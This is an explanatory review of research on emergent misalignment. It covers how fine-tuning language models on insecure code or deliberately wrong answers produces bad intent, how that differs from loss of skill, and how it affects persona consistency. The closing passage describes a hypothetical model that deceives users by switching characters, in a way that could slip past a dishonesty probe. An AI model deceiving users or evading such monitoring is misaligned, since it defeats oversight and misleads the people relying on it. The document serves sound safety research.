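Training on bad answers could make a model less capable, less well-intentioned or both. Knowledge tests suggest that these changes are largely separate. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on insecure code. GPT-4.1's average alignment score fell from 93.3 to 41.9 out of 100, and GPT-4o's fell from 93.2 to 67.7. None of the four models had a statistically detectable loss on MMLU exam questions, but the test used only 228 questions and could have missed a loss of two or three points.

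Fine-tuning a model on wrong facts can damage its knowledge more than fine-tuning it on a bad character's answers. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on incorrect advice lowered MMLU scores across subjects, while fine-tuning on answers in a malicious character's voice barely changed them. Wang and colleagues found a similar division among internal features. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, while adding a sarcasm feature caused factual errors.

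*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained a model to contradict its beliefs about a single subject, either Brexit or Germany's cannabis law. The model became misaligned, but its MMLU score stayed within about one point of the original. However, it scored five to eight points lower on following instructions than a model trained on true statements. Falsehoods about one subject probably damage general knowledge less than thousands of wrong answers to practical questions do.

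Losing skill can also make a model look worse-intentioned than it is, because a model that has forgotten a fact may be unable to resist a user who asserts the opposite. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models that lost more skill tended to change more in behaviour, but that the content of the training answers also had an effect that lost skill didn't explain. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 5 of 15 affected cases showed both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness. Stopping training early often prevented misalignment from insecure code but not from reckless medical advice, because the medical advice caused misalignment early in training.

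The experiments on reversing misalignment also show that a model can regain a good general character without fully losing a bad habit. Of the two models that Wang and colleagues restored to good behaviour, the one retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

These experiments don't test ordinary incompetence very well. The insecure answers in the datasets are flawed almost every time, and the bad advice came from language models told to give wrong answers. A beginner makes different mistakes, gets some things right and often admits to being unsure. In the table above, such signs would shift weight from the malicious writer to the careless one. A fair test would be to fine-tune a model on real beginners' code, then measure its skill in other subjects and its intentions. Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written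 data produced emergent misalignment, though Wang and colleagues did see mild misalignment in some slightly incoherent models trained on harmless human text. On current evidence, fine-tuning on deliberately bad answers produces bad intent beyond the training subject, and there is little reason to think that honest mistakes do so to the same degree.

### Behaviour that doesn't fit a persona

Later tests suggest that fine-tuning on different bad datasets can give the Assistant different characters rather than a single evil one. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fine-tuned one open model on six datasets and found that they produced distinct personas, which differed in how the models described themselves.

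Costa and Vicente argue that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play any character. They had each model answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, ten times per question. After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers, and their consistency when answering repeatedly as the same person fell by 75% on average. Training on secure code lowered consistency by 60%, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general.

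Some ordinary errors don't look like any person's behaviour either. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such failures to the network's limits. Similarly, a novelist who is wrong about the boiling point of water will give a chemist character the same mistake while still trying to portray a chemist. This explanation is reasonable for individual cases, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because it can explain any inhuman behaviour as a poor performance of a human character.

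A coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues is more informative. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user would flip a coin, then ask for help with a probability problem if it landed heads or with poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, so the model was continuing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. Post-training evidently changed what the model writes for the user as well as for the Assistant. The Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

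The second possibility becomes more important as developers use more reinforcement learning. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing a human game, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a human persona. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why assistants might still rely on personas. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the base model already had, and reusing a learned character is an easier way to do well in training than building something new. They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows. It seemed to them that the theory did not become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this training, but they find it plausible that it will become less useful in the future.

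In the debate that followed, one view was that reinforcement learning would keep the Assistant but gradually distort it until it resembled no one in the pretraining text. The Assistant would then still descend from a human character, but knowing this would do little to help predict its behavior.

A network could also learn a goal that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Suppose developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character is lying. One commenter suggested training a probe to detect a lying Assistant and checking whether the probe also detects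 this kind of switch. If it doesn't, monitoring the Assistant for dishonesty would miss the deception.
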